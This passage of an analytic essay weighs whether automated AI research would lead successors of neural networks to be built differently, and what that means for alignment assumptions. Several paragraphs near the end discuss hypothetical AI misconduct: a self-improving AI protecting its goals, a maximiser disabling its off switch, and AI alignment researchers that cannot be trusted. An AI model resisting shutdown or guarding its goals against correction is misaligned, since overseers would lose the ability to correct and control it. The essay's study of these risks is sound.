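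The employees' own estimates were far higher. The Indian Express reports that people using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Even if they were right, the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Saving researchers' time doesn't necessarily shorten their experiments, which may still need weeks on thousands of chips.

Data from other companies suggest that AI still needs a great deal of supervision. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* analyses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. AI systems succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, with the OpenAI figure adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part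 of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave the benchmark estimates three to four times as long as the internal figures.

These results don't contradict METR's. If a project contains thousands of short tasks, AI that completes most of them could greatly speed up the project even if it fails at nearly all long tasks. The essay makes a better challenge about the cause of the acceleration, citing the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that greater spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of it. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but companies can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

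McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The trend could change this quickly, though. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

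### Whether faster research would bring a new method

This evidence raises the most serious objection to the claim about probability, although none of it directly measures whether AI can invent a replacement for neural networks. Alexander's rule is based on calendar years, but finding a new method takes research, and AI could do many years' worth of research in one year.

If research goes twice as fast, five calendar years count as ten. The rule then gives deep learning a 62% chance of lasting instead of 76%, and neural networks an 88% chance instead of 93%. If research goes 24 times as fast, a single calendar year covers the full period in the table's last column. Even fairly conservative forecasts include such speeds. In most simulations of METR's simple model, research output grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035.

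This objection is much weaker against a forecast about the *first* transformative AI than against one about the systems that follow. A twofold speed-up is possible with present systems, but a 24-fold one would probably require something like a superhuman AI researcher. That system would itself be transformative, or close to it, and people would have to build it before the largest speed-up began. Judging by the evidence from 2026, it would very probably be a neural network.

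Automated researchers wouldn't necessarily look for a different method. The companies running them would have the same reason as today to keep improving what works. Forethought expects that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, the rapid progress that follows will come mostly from better software. New ideas would then have to run on existing chips, which suit neural networks. But Alexander thinks a growing number of researchers, eventually including AIs, will bring the next big advance sooner than his rule predicts.

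Automation could also remove a disadvantage of explicit rules, which is that people have to enter them by hand, as Cyc's makers did. A million AI programmers could write, test and revise the rules, so human labour would no longer limit how much knowledge a system could contain. Sutton's bitter lesson might still hold, since adding rules could stop helping beyond some point. But he drew that lesson from a time when writing rules took a lot of human labour.

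Lifland and colleagues want to slow AI development deliberately, through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If a government limited the size of training runs but allowed other research to continue, companies would have a new incentive to find methods that need less computation. Alignment researchers would get more time to study neural networks, but neural networks would also be more likely to be replaced by something else in that time.

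### Successors that are not neural networks

A comment on *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* extends the objection. Even if the first system smarter than people is a transformer trained by gradient descent, it may write the code for its successor, which could work quite differently. The commenter's examples are a hand-coded tree search, a transformer that learns by the brain's update rule, and a much more powerful version of SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that used hand-written rules to follow typed instructions about toy blocks. Human values would have to survive this second change too, and the commenter thinks preventing the change would be as hard as stopping AI progress now.

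The neural-network assumption can become less safe with each generation of AI. Suppose the first transformative system has a 0.95 chance of being a neural network, and each successor to a neural network has a 0.9 chance of being one too. The chance that the first system and its next five successors are all neural networks is then 0.95 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.56. If each generation takes two months, the chance falls from 0.95 to 0.56 in ten months.

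One answer is that people have to align only the first system, which can then work out how to align the next. If so, research on aligning neural networks may be enough, even if later systems aren't neural networks. But the first system has to aim for its successor to share human values, be good enough at alignment to achieve this, and refuse to build the successor until it can. Even a network with the right goals could build its successor too early if its developers were racing a competitor.

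A system's own goals might also slow a shift away from neural networks. Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would try to protect its goals. An AI that didn't know how to give those goals to a completely different kind of mind would have a reason not to build one. It might instead continue training a copy of its own weights, so its successors would also be neural networks. This applies even if the AI's goals are bad, so it supports the forecast that future AI will be neural networks more than it suggests that this would be good.

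### Whether ideal agents would survive the change better

A formal model of an agent doesn't mention weights or gradient descent, so it can apply equally well before and after a change in how AI is built. If a hand-coded planner replaces a neural network, a tool that reads the network's internal activity stops working. The theorem that an agent that reliably achieves many long-term goals must have learned a model of its environment still applies, if its conditions hold. So does the calculation that a maximiser with a suitable goal will disable its off switch.

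Expected utility theory might describe successors better than the first system. Omohundro's argument for coherence relies on an AI that can examine and redesign itself, which today's models can do only to a small extent. If he is right, automated research makes the ideal-agent assumption safer, even as it makes the neural-network assumption less safe. A forecaster might give "maximiser" a probability of 0.3 for the first transformative system and 0.6 for its fifth successor. That 0.6 is slightly above the illustrative 0.56 for networks, so the ideal-agent assumption would become the safer of the two. But Adam Bales's point about cyclic preferences and successors means that automated research isn't guaranteed to produce maximisers.

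Short timelines by themselves are a reason to expect the first transformative AI to be a neural network and to doubt that it will be a consistent maximiser. Transformative AI in 2027 would be a close descendant of present models, whose preferences still change with the wording of a question. Short timelines make little difference to the weaker assumption that future AI will be an agent of some kind.

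Short timelines also seem to count against agent foundations, because its results may be decades away. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues, however, that AIs could finish research that people start. People could use even a very incomplete theory to direct that work, and without one they would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement.

The essay's argument depends on early human work improving the direction of the research, for example by showing which definitions lead nowhere. Getting part of the work done early would save little time. Suppose a theory needs 30 years of human research and AI can do the work 50 times as fast. Starting from nothing, AI would take about seven months, and two more years of human work now would shorten that by only about two weeks.

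One commenter on the essay estimated that short timelines still cut the usefulness of this research by about a factor of ten, since the same hours could go into testing imminent systems. The same commenter worried that a mistaken theory could mislead the AI researchers. Another thought companies would need convincing before they gave such work enough computing power. A third replied that outsiders could use publicly available models. That would fail if companies kept their best systems to themselves, as Anthropic did with the unreleased models in METR's study. The most basic objection is that an AI that needs aligning may not be a trustworthy alignment researcher.

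That last objection applies to automated research on neural networks too, but people can more often check the results of that research. If an automated researcher claims that networks learn one skill before another, somebody can train a new network to test this. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem about agents follows from its axioms, but not whether a future AI will satisfy those axioms.
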